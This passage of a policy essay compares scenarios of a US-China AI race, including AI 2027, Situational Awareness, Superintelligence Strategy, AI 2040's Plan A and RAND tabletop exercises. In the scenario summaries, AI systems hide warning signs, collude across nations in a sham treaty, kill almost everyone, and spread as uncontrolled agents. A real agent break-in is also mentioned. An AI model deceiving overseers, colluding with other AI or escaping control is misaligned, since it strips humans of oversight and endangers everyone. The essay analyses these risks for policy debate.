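| Safety work | Quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear | Outside experts join, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down |
| American lead | Three months by November 2027 | Gone by December 2027 |
| China's wish for a mutual slowdown | The president refuses | Diplomats discuss it and nothing happens |
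| Agreement with China | 2029, a sham that suits the two countries' AI systems | July 2028, after the AI systems bargain with each other |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | AI obeys its American controllers, and China's government falls |

If two of the ten committee members change their votes, humanity survives.

Even the slowdown ending contains little restraint. A domestic scandal leads to a pause, but no new safety law supports it, and fear of China ends it after a few months. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. In February 2028 he rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose".

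#### The assumptions behind the two endings

In AI 2027, the case for racing depends on how much AI speeds up research. By September 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, so a two-month lead is enormous. If AI sped up research much less, OpenBrain could stop for a month and keep most of its lead, and Congress would have time to write a law. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress is too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

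The slowdown ending works because OpenBrain's rivals agree to merge into its project and because researchers learn to make a powerful model trustworthy in about three months. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo seems to agree that three months is too short. In a July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he thought it obvious that making such a model trustworthy would take longer, and probably more than a year.

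#### What the authors have revised

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have graded their early predictions and published several updates. In 2026 they judged that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. By July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028, roughly a year later than in the scenario.

Rodriguez and Cox report that he has also changed his mind about policy and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so it would slow down too. If he is right, the argument that wins the vote in the race ending is much weaker than it sounds. He favours, for example, making companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research.

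In *AI 2027*, China keeps up partly by stealing the American model Agent-2. Slowing American companies would therefore slow China less if the companies' models were easy to steal.

### A government project or mutual sabotage

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the government takes over AI development without a disaster prompting it. Aschenbrenner expected officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, as AI's abilities became obvious and the threat from Chinese espionage became harder to ignore. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running "The Project", with the leading researchers working in a secure facility and an enormous computing cluster under construction. He thought no other response was plausible, because a government would not leave such a powerful weapon to a start-up.

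*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, warns against such a project. They argue that China would notice it and have good reason to stop it before the United States gained lasting dominance. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect rivals to sabotage it. The methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter both sides from trying.

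The two works differ mainly on what China would do when it saw America pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large lead would persuade China to accept American terms, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expected China to attack first.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to know how far the other has got and to be able to do serious damage. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who refer to *Superintelligence Strategy*, are less confident that sabotage would do enough damage. In their slowdown ending, American cyberattacks reduce DeepCent's speed by 25 percent and later by 40 percent, which helps OpenBrain but doesn't make either side stop. A crisis could make deterrence by sabotage even more dangerous, because if an AI training centre failed for an innocent reason, its owners might suspect sabotage and retaliate.

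### Stories that end in a pause or a treaty

The most direct example of a disaster that stops AI development is "The Corked Bottle", one of several possible futures described by the American research organisation RAND. In it, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt work on AGI. RAND's analysts consider such a response conceivable, but the scenario does not show how likely it is.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which sets out a much more detailed route to a treaty. It describes the scenario, called Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

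The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains the turning point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Several "Mythos moments" (alarms like the one over Anthropic's hacking model), rather than a single catastrophe, convince the American government that it is losing control. Its analysts still insist that China would exploit a unilateral slowdown, so the president proposes joint rules. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive.

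Under the treaty, both governments control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is a serious answer to Bessent's objection. However, Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, so a president who wanted such a deal during a crisis would first need a temporary arrangement.

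The politics are less convincing. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy requires. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance, and see a roughly 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Even at 15 percent, the chance of a deal that avoided both outcomes for ten years would be only about 8 percent. In his interview, Kokotajlo puts the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

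A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out the missing possibility that the government might take over AI companies if voters dislike them and officials regard AI as a weapon. A takeover would not require an agreement with China, and *AI 2027* had already described something close to it.

Plan A recognises that the same alarm could support different policies. SmarterX, an AI education company, lists the five plans competing in the story's 2028 presidential election: a verified slowdown with other countries, an American-led coalition against China, strong safety rules that use up the American lead, a lightly regulated race, and a worldwide moratorium. These plans cover most of the real disagreement, but the authors had to choose which one won.

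### Exercises with officials and experts

A tabletop exercise gives the decisions to other people. Its designers still write the crisis, but they don't know what the players will recommend.

RAND has run the largest published series of AGI games. Girven counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Sessions usually last two hours and require no preparation from players.

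*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant exercise, in which the attribution of an attack changes halfway through. Each of its four sessions was designed for ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, who acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the first round, they learned of a huge cyberattack on the United States that the government was struggling to attribute. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks around the world, with no known motive.

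Players wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. For example, if the president had ordered cyberattacks on China in the first week, he would find it hard to ask Chinese engineers for help in the second. The players therefore wanted to know much sooner who was responsible.

They also doubted that the government could stop agents that had spread so far. They prioritised quick analysis of AI models, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a plan made in advance to find and shut down infected systems. None of these is a limit on developers or a programme to build better AI. People in an emergency may think first about ending it and leave the argument over regulation or racing until later.

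For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would not require them to settle that question.

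Another game, Intelligence Rising, covers years instead of a week. Its players run governments and AI companies, and decide both how to develop the technology and how to respond to problems. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games and found that races were destabilising and that good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. The paper relies on what facilitators noticed, so it doesn't measure how much more often players cooperated after a crisis than without one.

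These exercises are better evidence than a story with a fixed plot, but real officials would face weeks of argument and commercial lobbying, and would have their own careers to consider. A RAND player who recommends cooperation with China doesn't have to defend it in public, and no one in the room represents the voters who might punish the president.

### How well the stories match 2026

The theft and the leaked memo in *AI 2027* are both set in 2027, so nobody can check those predictions yet. Some smaller details look accurate. Alexander credits the story with anticipating something like the fight over Fable, and the June order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees resembles the clearances that push foreigners out of OpenBrain. The story also has China's best company about six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to some real estimates.

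The politics have differed more from *AI 2027*, in which a whistleblower exposes the dangerous model, the trailing companies ask for regulation while the leader resists, and the White House prefers a larger lead to arms control. In reality, OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' break-in, the heads of leading companies endorsed a slowdown, and the White House agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents while continuing to race.

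The largest omission in *AI 2027* is ordinary American politics. State governments barely appear, although they wrote the main safety rules now in force. Congress mostly sends subpoenas, though in the slowdown ending it also approves payments for displaced workers. This is close to Congress's actual record in 2026, but a new Democratic majority might do more.

Plan A predicts that candidates in 2028 will compete with dramatic proposals. This had hardly begun by August 2026. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that only two potential candidates, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, had expressed any support for even a pause on data centres. Some Democratic strategists thought this caution was a mistake and that a Republican might take up the issue first.

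### Whether stories about a race encourage one

A vivid story about an AI race could persuade powerful readers to speed up AI development. This concern is clearest with *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to win, but it also applies to *AI 2027*. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 about pausing AI, Vance was unsure because China might not pause too. He had taken the danger seriously, but he still made the argument that wins the committee's vote in the scenario's race ending.

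Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that they wrote a forecast and do not recommend either ending. They wanted people to see where current trends might lead and to look for something better. The race ending gives little reason to race, because the country that votes for speed loses everything to its own AI.

The slowdown ending is a greater problem for this defence. An American reader could conclude that the country should pause briefly, concentrate its computing power in one company and then beat China, because in the story this brings prosperity and a world government under American control. A Chinese official would read that American AI helps to overthrow the Communist Party, and might decide that China must not fall behind.

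Plan A replies more fully by offering readers who fear a race a detailed alternative. Alexander writes that the team released it in the spirit of Milton Friedman's advice to have a plan ready before a crisis. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy even to an audience that would probably not listen. A finished plan could matter a great deal in the first weeks after a disaster, as the old wiretapping and banking proposals did after 9/11, but supporters of a race also have plans ready.
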